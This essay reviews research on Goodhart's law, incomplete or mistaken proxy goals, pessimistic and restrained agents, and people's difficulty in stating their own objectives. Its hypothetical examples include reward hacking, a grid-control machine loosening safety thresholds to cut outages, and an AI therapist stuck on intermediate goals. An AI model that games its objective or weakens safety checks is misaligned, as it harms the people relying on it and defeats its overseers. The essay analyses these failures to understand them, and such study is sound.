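Some agents restrict themselves to familiar actions by assuming that unfamiliar ones may turn out badly. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with many *world-models*, or hypotheses about what will follow from its actions and how much reward it will receive. The agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

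Suppose an agent has two world-models, and gives the first a probability of 97% and the second 3%. A familiar action earns 0.6 in both, while a new action earns 0.9 in the first and nothing in the second. An ordinary maximiser would take the new action, which has an expected reward of about 0.87. A 95% pessimistic agent would take it too, because the first model alone covers more than 95% of its belief. A 99% pessimistic agent must also include the second model, so it values the new action at zero and takes the familiar one.

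An agent like this would seldom try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who might be a person. The agent is more likely to let the mentor act when it thinks the mentor could do much better than the agent would in its own worst case. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. They also prove that, for a broad class of events that have never happened before, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that it almost certainly never causes one. The designers don't have to list the events they are worried about.

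This proposal comes closer than the others to protecting against unknown mistakes. But the agent's calculations would be impossible to carry out in full, and the proofs assume that the true world-model is among those it considers. The agent also gives up good opportunities whenever the harm it guards against would not have happened. The guarantee covers only unprecedented harm, so it would not stop an agent from neglecting its family for money, as many people have done.

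### Rules against acts that seem justified

People can also limit the damage from their own mistakes by ruling out certain acts in advance. In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that a person should refuse to do some things, such as murdering an innocent person who has helped her, even when she seems to have a good argument for them. She is much more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception. He thinks people are especially prone to such mistakes when the conclusion would give them power.

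Suppose that stealing would do more good than harm in one situation out of every 1,000. A careful person recognises 90% of these exceptions, but in 2% of the other situations she wrongly thinks that stealing is justified. Out of a million situations, she will correctly think stealing is justified in 900 and wrongly think so in 19,980. So when she is convinced that she ought to steal, she has only about a 4% chance of being right, and she would usually do better to follow a rule against stealing.

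The rule also stops her from stealing in the 900 situations where she should. She would do better on average without it if each justified theft did more than about 22 times as much good as each unjustified theft did harm. Rules therefore make most sense for acts that are seldom justified, easy to rationalise and very harmful when the reasoning behind them is wrong.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argues in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) that maximising something is dangerous if it isn't exactly the right thing to maximise. He is writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and he thinks its members are far from knowing what the right thing is. He recommends moderation, and respect for ordinary standards of conduct such as honesty.

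Rules and ordinary standards can themselves be mistaken, as Huckleberry Finn's were when he believed it was wrong to help a slave escape. Following a rule protects someone from errors in her own reasoning, but she then relies on whoever made the rule.

### Whether expected utility already includes restraint

Defenders of expected utility can reply that this restraint is unnecessary. *AISC team report* (2023), a study of "soft optimisation", considers an agent whose beliefs about its goals perfectly capture all the available information. Maximising expected utility over those beliefs would be optimal. The agent might still be unlucky, but it could not have chosen better with what it knew.

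To illustrate this reply, suppose a machine can make an ordinary trade that would earn £1 million or an unusual one that would earn £3 million. It assigns a 1% chance to the unusual trade causing £1 billion of harm that its stated goal leaves out. Once it counts that harm, the unusual trade has an expected value of £3 million − £10 million = −£7 million, so it makes the ordinary trade without any special rule about caution. If it puts the chance at 0.1%, the unusual trade has an expected value of £2 million, and a policy that forbids it loses £1 million on average. Restraint therefore either leads to the same choice as correct maximising or does worse on average.

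Much the same is true of the other remedies. Shrinking an estimate is just a way of using all the evidence. Stopping a search early makes sense when searching takes a lot of time or computation, and adopting a rule makes sense when it prevents more harm than it causes. In the title of a post listed in *Quantilization*, Taylor herself described quantilisers as maximising expected utility subject to a limit on costs.

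One response denies that agents must maximise expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that neither rationality nor practical necessity requires it, so designers can build machines that behave more like tools, with coherent preferences only within a limited task. Thoma's arguments would support the claim about rationality. But a restrained agent can be rational and still get less of what it wants, so this response does not answer the objection that restraint is a loss.

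A better response is that no real agent has the beliefs the reply assumes. Abram Demski points out in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that averaging several slightly wrong goals produces another slightly wrong goal. The average may withstand more optimisation than any of them alone, but it could still fail badly if optimised hard enough. If the true goal isn't among the candidates, more evidence need not lead the agent to it.

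An agent can act against the true goal even when that goal is on its list. Suppose it gives the true goal a probability of 30% and two false goals 35% each. One act scores 1 on both false goals and 0 on the true one, for an expected value of 0.7. Another scores 0.6 on all three, for an expected value of 0.6. The agent chooses the first act, which has the worst possible score on the true goal. Demski accepts that plausible goals usually have a lot in common, which makes such cases less likely. A reply in the discussion adds that the agent can avoid many of them if it knows that losing any one important thing would be disastrous, but someone has to give the agent that further information about the goal.

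An agent can learn from experience that its estimates tend to be too high, and Demski thinks this deals with much of the ordinary optimiser's curse. This learning helps less with extreme actions, which the agent has rarely or never tried. The *AISC team report* notes that the actions that look best usually lie outside the range where designers have much data on true value. The agent's judgement of these actions therefore depends heavily on its initial assumptions.

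Restraint may be a loss only by the machine's own estimates. The machine put the risk of the unusual trade at 0.1%, and so expected to gain £1 million more from it than from the ordinary one. If the real risk was 2%, the trade had an expected value of −£17 million, and a policy that prevented it would have saved money. The machine could instead have overestimated the risk, but the optimiser's curse gives a reason to expect the opposite, because among many possible trades, those that look best will tend to be those whose risks the machine has underestimated. A perfect reasoner would correct for this, but a real one would have to estimate the size of the correction and could get that wrong too.

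So the reply seems right about ideal agents but unconvincing about real ones. Karnofsky demands stronger evidence for ideas with stranger practical implications, and he takes a similar view of this habit. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *The best cause will disappoint you*, he calls his way of thinking "a more intellectually tractable approximation" to the ideal.

Someone still has to decide how much the agent should optimise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that limiting a machine's capabilities by the right amount can avoid disaster and still produce valuable results. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues,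 2025) gives a method for finding that point when a language model writes several answers and a program picks the one with the highest score. However, the method compares those scores with the true quality of the answers, and someone with an undetected mistake in her goal doesn't have that information.

An agent can still respond with restraint to doubts that are too vague to hedge against. Susan, the doctor, could not hedge against a theory she had not thought of, but if she suspected there was one, she might be less willing to depart from what good doctors ordinarily do. She would only have to judge that their usual practice was tolerable, not work out every way her own goal might be wrong.

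If Joan never doubts that her salary is all there is to a good life, she has no reason to hedge or to optimise less. Designers can build restraint into a machine even if its goals give it no reason for restraint, but Joan would have to adopt it herself, perhaps because she has noticed how often other people are wrong about what they want.

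## How wrong a goal must be before better pursuit does harm

How much restraint an agent needs depends partly on whether a small error in its goal does only a little harm when the agent pursues that goal well. Suppose Joan has ten hours a day to divide between paid work, *x*, and her family, *y*. The true value of her day is √*x* + √*y*, so the first hour of either does her more good than the tenth. Joan measures her life by her salary, so she tries to make *x* as large as possible.

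| Hours of work (what Joan measures) | Hours with family | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Joan has the wrong goal throughout, but pursuing it improves her life until she works five hours a day. She is worse off than at the start only once she works more than nine hours, and she will work that much only if she is good at finding work.

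This is an example of *Goodhart's law*. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once people used them for control, and Strathern later turned this into the familiar saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that the same rise and fall is very likely in a wide range of environments where a machine learns by trial and error to earn rewards. But whether a proxy becomes harmful depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026).

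### Goals that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study agents whose goal omits something that matters. Their model makes the following assumptions:

- True utility depends on several attributes of the world and rises with each of them.
- Raising any attribute uses up resources, and the total is limited.
- The agent maximises a proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, but it leaves at least one out.
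- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

They first prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If Joan still had an hour with her family, she could raise her score by spending it at work, so the score would not yet be at its maximum.

This need not be bad, because the omitted attributes might hardly matter. The main theorem gives a condition under which it must be bad. For any level of true utility, consider all the states that reach at least that level within the resource limit, ignoring the attributes' lowest possible values. Suppose this set is always *compact*, which here means that going far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or makes the world worse than the chosen level. Then pursuing any incomplete proxy eventually makes true utility arbitrarily low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.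 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that there is no such guarantee if the set is not always compact.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), gives an example with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True utility is *x* + *y*, the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. The best attainable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Neth sets the lowest possible beauty at zero, but the result changes dramatically if beauty can fall further:

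| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness when the proxy is at its maximum | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

The agent gives up 100 units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, because beauty has no weight in its goal.

This happens largely because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical conditions, the theorem applies if the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as an attribute grows. Without diminishing returns, an incomplete goal may be harmless. For example, if true utility is *x* + 2*y*, the proxy is *y* and the resource limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, each unit the agent moves from *x* to *y* raises true utility by one.

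Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four scores. The squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100, so the best total is 20, with 5 for each. Maximising only the sum of revenue and engagement brings each of them to about 7.07 and the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, optimising any pair of attributes eventually left the designers worse off than when they started.

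### When an incomplete goal leaves things worse

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies do harm. It is too weak in one way, because it can hold when no harm occurs. If the agent in his example starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, the condition holds, but true utility still rises from 4 to 4.25 because beauty cannot fall below zero.

In another way, compactness is too strong, because it never holds if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Rescaling true utility so that it never fell below zero would not change how states rank. Maximising happiness would still ruin beauty, but the theorem would no longer apply.

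Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance:* in every attainable state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest value.
- *Actual Balance:* at least one omitted feature is above its lowest value now, and every attainable state in which that feature is at its lowest is worse than the present one.

Maximising the proxy does not lead to the best outcome if Minimal Balance holds, and it eventually leaves things worse than they are now if Actual Balance holds. Both conditions hold for Joan when she works one hour and spends nine with her family. Her best day has five hours of each, and no day without her family is worth more than 3.16, which is less than her current day is worth.

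Suppose instead that Joan works for two hours, spends two with her family and wastes the other six. Her day is worth 2.83, so working all ten hours would improve it. Minimal Balance still holds, but Actual Balance does not. An incomplete goal is therefore less dangerous to someone whose life is going badly or who has plenty of unused time. Actual Balance requires only that some states are better than others, so a person can accept it without believing that exact numbers measure how good a life is.

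Neth also suggests measuring how much is lost by pursuing a proxy. Joan's *ideal proxy loss* is the difference between the value of her best possible day and the value of the day she gets by maximising salary, 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31. Finding out and pursuing what she really wants is worthwhile if doing so would lose her less than that. Her *actual proxy loss* is the difference between the value of the day she started with and the value of the salary-maximising day, 4 − 3.16 = 0.84.

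Neth has several doubts about how far the model applies. It covers proxies that leave features out, but a proxy could include every feature and weight them wrongly. Some of the results also extend to proxies that people use only because they correlate with what matters. The model mostly ignores uncertainty, includes no other agents, and attributes every change in the world to the agent's optimisation. Most importantly, the theorems concern only where the process ends, not how long it takes to get there or whether things improve first.

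Neth argues that a utility function that includes everything people value would be too complicated to write down and use, while maximising a simple one, such as money, will probably do harm in the end. He concludes that decision procedures based on maximising some measure of good consequences are often self-defeating in the long run, and he applies this to cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism.

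Neth argues that a machine, like the madman who wants a nuclear war, could have coherent preferences and still kill everyone. The danger therefore remains even if decision theory requires only coherent preferences, not a written utility function.

That seems right, but the dilemma shows only that maximising a fixed proxy indefinitely is a bad policy under certain conditions, not that people should avoid proxies. Neth himself accepts that proxies often make things better in the short run, as Joan's does for her first four extra hours of work.

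### Treating a means as an end

Mill's misers have a different kind of defective goal, because they want money for its own sake when it was originally only a means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, calculate how much reward an agent can lose through such a mistake in an example with three states. The *common* state has a reward of 0, the *instrumental* state −1 and the *terminal* state *M*.

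Suppose Joan's time is divided into ordinary weeks, weeks of exhausting overtime, and holidays with her whole family. If she looks for overtime in an ordinary week, she has a probability *p* of getting it the following week. After a week of overtime, she can take a holiday or work more overtime. After a holiday, she returns to ordinary weeks.

If Joan always moves on to the next state when she can, then for every ordinary week she spends an average of *p* weeks on overtime and *p* on holiday. Her average reward is therefore:

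true average = *p* × (*M* − 1) / (1 + 2*p*)

Suppose *M* is 20 and Joan's goal is correct except that she values overtime at +1 instead of −1. By her own measure, she scores 1 a week if she stays on overtime forever and *p* × (20 + 1) / (1 + 2*p*) a week if she keeps moving on.

| Chance of leaving the common state | Proxy score for moving on | Proxy score for staying on overtime | What she does | True average reward |
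|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 21/17, or about 1.24 | 1 | Moves on | 19/17, or about 1.12 |
| 1/100 | 21/102, or about 0.21 | 1 | Stays | −1 |

With a chance of 1/15, the mistake is harmless, because Joan does what she would have done with the right goal. With a chance of 1/100, she works overtime forever and gets the lowest possible average reward, when she could have had about 0.19. Her behavior switches at 1/19. Her goal is equally wrong in both cases, but at 1/100 the wait for another holiday would be so long that she prefers the small reward she can have every week.

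The rarer the opportunity, the smaller the mistake needed to keep Joan on overtime. When the chance is 1/15, she stays only if she values overtime at more than 1.25, but when the chance is 1/100, any value above about 0.2 is enough.

Marklund and his co-authors prove a more general result about goals that mix a state's reward with its *value*, which includes the rewards likely to follow from that state. However small the share of value in the mixture, the best policy for the mistaken goal earns −1 if *M* is large enough and *p* is small enough.

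A machine could easily acquire such a goal by watching people. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method for learning people's goals assumes that their choices reflect immediate rewards. Marklund et al. prove that if people's choices also depend on what they expect later, then given unlimited data comparing single steps, this method learns the value of each state instead of its reward.

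The theorem about severe harm covers only the three-state example, and the paper acknowledges that its definition of mixing reward with value is probably too strict for real cases. It says similar problems are likely wherever the best states are hard to revisit and an unpleasant but promising state is easy to stay in. For example, an AI therapist might treat compulsive hand-washing by asking patients to resist for a minute at a time. If it valued these short successes for their own sake, it could repeat the exercise forever, since a cured patient would stop coming. The company running it would presumably notice and correct this, but the therapist might then get stuck on another intermediate step.

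### Goals that are right almost everywhere

Designers might hope to prevent such failures by checking that a machine's values agree with people's in nearly every case. Cross and colleagues ask how strict this check would have to be. They call a goal *catastrophic* if the expected value of the world to people falls to the lowest possible level as the machine's power to optimise grows without limit, whatever its starting point and method of optimising.

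In their railway example, two trains approach a junction where a machine controls two switches. Turning either train slows it down, and turning both makes them crash.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The machine has the right values for three of the four settings and still crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people consider no state perfect but prefer some states to others, a single wrong value is enough to make a goal catastrophic. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, so a check would have to rule out even a single error among more than a million values. The result is less severe if people consider some states perfect. As long as they distinguish at least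 three levels of value, a catastrophic goal must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other.

In a world that varies continuously, some catastrophic goal will pass any check of this kind, however small the errors it allows and however rare they must be. Cross and colleagues construct such a goal by starting with people's true values and adding, at the worst possible state, a spike so narrow that the check will almost certainly miss it.

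They also address Neth's point about proxies that include everything but weight it wrongly. Suppose Joan has ten hours to divide between work and her family, and values an hour of work at 1 and an hour with her family at 0.99. Her goal includes both, but she works all ten hours because she has overlooked diminishing returns. More generally, a goal that rises with everything people care about at least leads to a state where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. But if people find even one of these states terrible, some goal of this kind leads to it. In the paper's example, the goal of a restaurant's AI system includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the system could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

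These theorems prove that catastrophic goals exist, but not that they are typical. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect that the most natural goals to pass a strict check would be well aligned. To estimate the risk, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible goal.

In the railway example, suppose training gives one randomly chosen setting a random score between 0 and 1 and scores the others correctly. The machine crashes the trains only if the randomly scored setting is the one that causes the crash and its score is above 0.9, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%.

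But suppose there are a million settings, people value none of them above 0.9, and training gives one in a thousand a random score. About a hundred settings will then score above 0.9 by mistake, and the machine will choose one of these. If most settings cause a crash, the machine will probably crash the trains, even though 99.9% of its scores are correct. Whether catastrophic goals are rare therefore depends on how many options the machine has and whether its errors are scattered at random. Errors from real training may follow more of a pattern, which could make the outcome better or worse.

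Marklund and colleagues, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information designers would have to supply to make a goal safe. The amount is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the machine needs to know about. It needs to know about many because most will be unattainable. They suggest that describing one outcome for a machine that writes and runs software could take terabytes, and that the machine might need descriptions of millions or billions of outcomes.

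This estimate probably exaggerates the problem. The main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, but someone who knows that a train crash is bad at one junction also knows that it is bad at the next. The paper considers a simple form of generalisation, in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argues that the amount of information needed might still be prohibitive. It leaves other forms for later work.

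In this model, harm comes from competence. A robot that acts at random will probably just fall over, whereas a very capable robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. The paper also imagines a capable machine that runs an electricity grid and tries to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the machine loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which risks a much larger blackout.

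### Frequent small errors and rare large ones

The proportion of cases that a goal gets right is therefore a poor guide to its safety. The size of the errors may matter more. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a proxy score as the sum of true utility and an error:

proxy = true utility + error

They consider an agent that picks at random among the options whose proxy score is above some threshold. How the average true utility changes as the threshold rises depends on whether the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extremely large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution.

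Suppose true utility is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One proxy is wrong about every option, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A second proxy is exactly right about 999 options in every 1,000 but adds 100 points to the other one, regardless of how good it is. This crudely imitates a heavy-tailed error.

| Options the agent picks from | Average true utility with frequent small errors | Average true utility with rare huge errors |
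|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0 |

The second proxy is better until the agent becomes very selective. At that point, the proxy has overrated nearly all the options the agent picks from, and they are no better on average than options picked at random. With the first proxy, true utility keeps rising as the agent becomes more selective.

Kwa and his co-authors prove that this pattern is general, assuming the errors are independent of true utility. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than true utility, the gain from selecting harder eventually disappears. If their tail is light enough and there is no limit to how good an option can be, average true utility rises without limit as selection gets harder.

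Keeping a machine's behaviour close to normal on average does not always help. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the machine could behave normally almost all the time but very occasionally do something with an enormous proxy score. This could make its average proxy score arbitrarily high with no gain in true utility. A quantiliser would at least limit how often this happened.

In this model, independent errors can make optimisation useless but not harmful, since the worst result is an average option. Optimisation does harm only if whatever raises the error also tends to lower true utility, as when Joan's extra hours of work take time from her family. Kwa and his co-authors think that errors probably aren't independent in practice, and they found that their good result does not hold under some intuitive ways of relaxing the assumption.

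Maier and colleagues argue that the plausible default under strong optimisation is for true utility to fall as the proxy rises, perhaps without limit. They say this because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions that guarantee a better outcome. This is a good reason for caution, but a proxy without that guarantee isn't necessarily harmful.

### Proxies that never mislead

A proxy would be safe to pursue at any strength if raising it never lowered true utility. Skalse and his co-authors call such a proxy *unhackable*. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains the condition more exactly: no policy can have a higher expected proxy score than another but a lower expected true utility.

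For example, suppose three jobs are worth 3, 2 and 0 to Joan, and her proxy scores them 1, 1 and 0. The proxy gives the first two the same score, but it never ranks a worse job above a better one, so it is unhackable if she simply picks a job.

Now suppose she can also choose a lottery with a 90% chance of the best job and a 10% chance of the worst. Its expected true value is 2.7, better than taking the second job for certain. But its expected proxy score is 0.9, lower than the second job's score of 1, so adding the lottery has made the proxy hackable.

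Skalse and his co-authors proved in 2022 that this happens very generally. If an agent can vary the probabilities of its actions freely, even within a small range, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the agent's policies exactly as true utility does or give them all the same score. If the agent has only a finite set of policies, there is nearly always an unhackable proxy that differs from true utility. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this second result and shows that the first still holds when the agent considers only policies close to the best.

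The definition is strict, because a single tiny reversal makes a proxy hackable. Joan's proxy is hackable once she can choose lotteries, but maximising it still gets her a job worth at least 2. The theorem shows that almost no simplified goal is perfectly safe, which is much weaker than showing that most are dangerous.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks the same question about an agent with the right goal and slightly wrong beliefs about what its actions will do. Here the harm depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, that *d* is the largest error in the agent's probabilities for what happens next, and that designers will tolerate a reversal of up to *t* in the ranking of two policies. The paper proves that the agent can safely plan over a horizon of:

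safe horizon = [(1 + *t*) + √((1 − *t*)² + 4*t*/*d*)] / 2

If *t* is 1 and *d* is 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, so beliefs a hundred times more accurate let the agent plan only about nine times as far ahead. Planning further can therefore do harm even when the goal is right, although an agent is more likely to discover a false belief through experience than a false goal.

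### When better pursuit still helps

Protecting whatever an incomplete goal leaves out can make it safe to pursue. Suppose again that Joan works for two hours, spends two with her family and wastes the other six. If she maximises her salary without restriction, she works all ten hours and the value of her day rises from 2.83 to 3.16. If she first reserves two hours for her family, she works eight and the value rises to 4.24. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an agent holds every omitted attribute fixed, and its proxy correctly values the rest given those fixed levels, every gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. It is hard, however, to hold many attributes fixed when nobody has listed them.

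People can also change the proxy as circumstances change. When Joan works one hour and spends nine with her family, a little more work is worth three times as much to her as the same amount of extra family time, so pursuing salary helps her. At five hours of each, the two are worth the same, and she should stop adding work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such updates guarantee improvement if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react and never reduces one thing without gaining as much as possible of another. If the machine might waste resources, only switching it off immediately guarantees that people avoid a loss.

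If a machine also holds everything else fixed while it trades the attribute that currently matters most against the one that matters least, it will eventually reach the best possible state. Neth objects that this would require people to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and that people use proxies because they can't do this.

Limiting the machine's power requires less knowledge of the true goal, at least in principle. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call *Goldilocks' Law*: under a mild condition, however little information designers can supply, some proxy pursued with some limited amount of optimisation pressure does better than acting without any information. But designers can't learn from the proof which proxy to choose or how much pressure to apply.

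Neth recommends "chill optimization", in which the agent pursues the best proxy it has, stops when things start to get worse, and looks for a better proxy before continuing. The agent needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but that can be hard to tell because the effects may be delayed or something else may have caused the change. The decline may also be small at first. When Joan goes from five hours of work to six, the value of her day falls by only about 0.02, which she would hardly notice. Going from nine hours to ten lowers it by 0.84, nearly two-thirds of the entire fall.

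## Evidence on how well people know and pursue their goals

Joan could more easily follow Neth's advice to stop when things get worse if she knew everything that mattered to her and could tell how much of it she had. Psychologists and decision analysts have studied how well people can state their goals and whether pursuing them more deliberately leaves people better off.

### What people leave out

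Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list every objective relevant to choosing an MBA programme. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28, such as location and the range of electives, and matched these with what they had already written. An objective that a student ticked but had not written down counted as an omission.

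The 62 students who correctly completed this first study ticked an average of 13.6 objectives, but had thought of only 6.0 of them. Of these students, 71% had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10% had missed the highest. All 62 had already chosen a programme in real life, so they had presumably thought about the question before.

In a second study, 70 executive MBA students ranked their objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had written themselves. This time, 35% had missed their most important objective. In a third study, 28 students looking for a summer internship had a week to think, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people. They still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a nine-point scale of importance, they gave the missed objectives an average of 6.8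 and the others 7.4.

The master list may have suggested objectives that the students didn't already have. Someone who reads "allows me to meet interesting people" may agree that this would be nice without ever having wanted it from an internship. Bond and colleagues added an extra objective, mentoring other employees, to the ratings in the third study, and the students gave it only 2.9. So the students weren't rating everything highly, but this doesn't prove that the objectives they ticked were already their goals. If Joan's idea of a good life is indeterminate, a list may help her decide what she wants rather than remind her of it.

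The studies also count terminal and instrumental goals together. A student who writes "a good job after graduation" and forgets "networking contacts" has only left out a means to something she listed. That could still lead her to a worse choice, but it is less serious than forgetting an end. It would therefore be an exaggeration to say that people forget half of what they ultimately want. But some students matched items very generously. One counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as the same objective as meeting senior managers. Bond and colleagues therefore think their figures understate how much people miss.

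This evidence doesn't show that the students chose badly, because people can give weight to something in a choice without being able to name it when asked.

### Prompts that help

Bond, Carlson and Keeney also looked for ways to help people list more of their objectives. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), they found that showing MBA students examples made their lists less complete. Students who saw four sample objectives missed an average of 10.8 of the objectives they later ticked, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no examples. The examples may have kept their attention on similar objectives.

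In a larger experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the missing ones matter just as much.

| Request | Average number of objectives added |
|---|---|
| No warning: review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
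| Warning: add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning: add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning: add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning: add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning: add any more, using four categories | 3.56 |

The students rated the added objectives about as highly as the original ones, at 7.23 and 7.28 out of 9. Most of them had just read that missing objectives are equally important, which may have influenced their ratings.

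More than 80% of students added something with the warning, compared with only 20% without it, even though it didn't specify what they had missed. This is encouraging for someone like Joan, who can't hedge against an error in her goal unless she suspects one. A general warning that people tend to leave things out may be enough to make her look for what is missing, though it can't guarantee that she will find it.

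People outside business schools leave things out too. Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019), in *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, studied 71 people with a stake in five real decisions about wastewater systems in Switzerland. On their own, participants named an average of 3.3 objectives. A master list raised this to 12, while suggesting categories or asking people to take another perspective made no substantial difference. Writing a master list need not take many people, since five to nine participants were enough to produce the 30 to 38 distinct objectives in each case. Pooling lists makes sense for a sewage system that many people will share, but it is less clearly useful to Joan, because other people's goals are only a rough guide to hers.

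A language model could also draft the list. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert compared objectives listed by GPT-4o Mini, a small and now outdated model, with experts' objectives for six organisational and policy decisions. Most of the model's objectives were sensible individually, but its lists left out important ones. Two lists for evacuating large buildings, for example, omitted the risk to rescuers. The model also mixed means with ends, even when the prompt told it not to. Keeney, whose work supplied the benchmark for the evacuation lists, called both "better than most individuals could create" but unsuitable for a careful analysis. According to INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*, the lists improved significantly when the researchers combined step-by-step prompting with expert criticism and revision. Newer models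 may well need less help.

### Explaining a preference can change it

Putting reasons into words can also distort a choice. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), a study of 49 students, those who analysed why they liked or disliked several strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than those who only rated them. But students needn't share the experts' taste, so this doesn't show that those who analysed their reasons did worse by their own standards.

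In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) asked people how they felt about something they had chosen earlier. Forty-three female students at the University of Virginia looked at posters of a Monet and a Van Gogh and at three humorous posters. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then picked a poster to take home, with nobody watching. Of those who had not analysed their reasons, 95% took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 64% of those who had.

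About three and a half weeks later, a researcher phoned the students and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it. She also asked how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The students who had analysed their reasons were about 0.7 standard deviations less satisfied. That is a large difference, but with only 40 people, the true effect could be close to zero or twice as big.

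Wilson and colleagues think people can easily explain a joke but find it hard to put the appeal of a painting into words. The students who gave reasons found about twice as many things to like as to dislike in the humorous posters. They then adopted the preferences those reasons implied, but their old tastes returned once the poster was on the wall. The same could happen to Joan, who can state exactly how much more the bank would pay but may struggle to say why an ordinary evening at home matters.

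This explanation works less well for the students who took a painting. Those who had analysed their reasons were also less satisfied than those in the other group. If the harm came from choosing the wrong poster, they should have been just as satisfied. The groups are too small to settle the matter, but explaining a preference may spoil some of the pleasure even when it doesn't change the choice.

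The effect seemed stronger among students who had taken few art courses. Wilson and colleagues don't conclude that people should avoid introspection. They note that attending to a feeling without trying to explain it does not have the same effect, and that someone choosing a can opener can probably give her real reasons. Their result is also compatible with Bond's advice to write longer lists of objectives, because on this account the students with the posters went wrong by trusting the few reasons that came easily.

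Other psychologists went further and claimed that people make better complex decisions when something distracts them from thinking about the options. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker repeated one of the main experiments with 98 students, combined the results of 17 experiments, and found little evidence for this claim. Scientific American reports that a larger test by Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, *On making the right choice* (2015), found no evidence of an advantage. These experiments compared thinking with distraction, so they don't directly test the poster result, but they count against a general policy of not thinking.

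### Searching for the best job

Satisficing might leave people more content than looking for the best. *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) followed 548 students at 11 American colleges and universities through their final-year job search. In November 2001, the students reported in a questionnaire how much they tended to maximise, including whether they kept checking other radio stations while listening to one they liked. They answered further questions in February and May.

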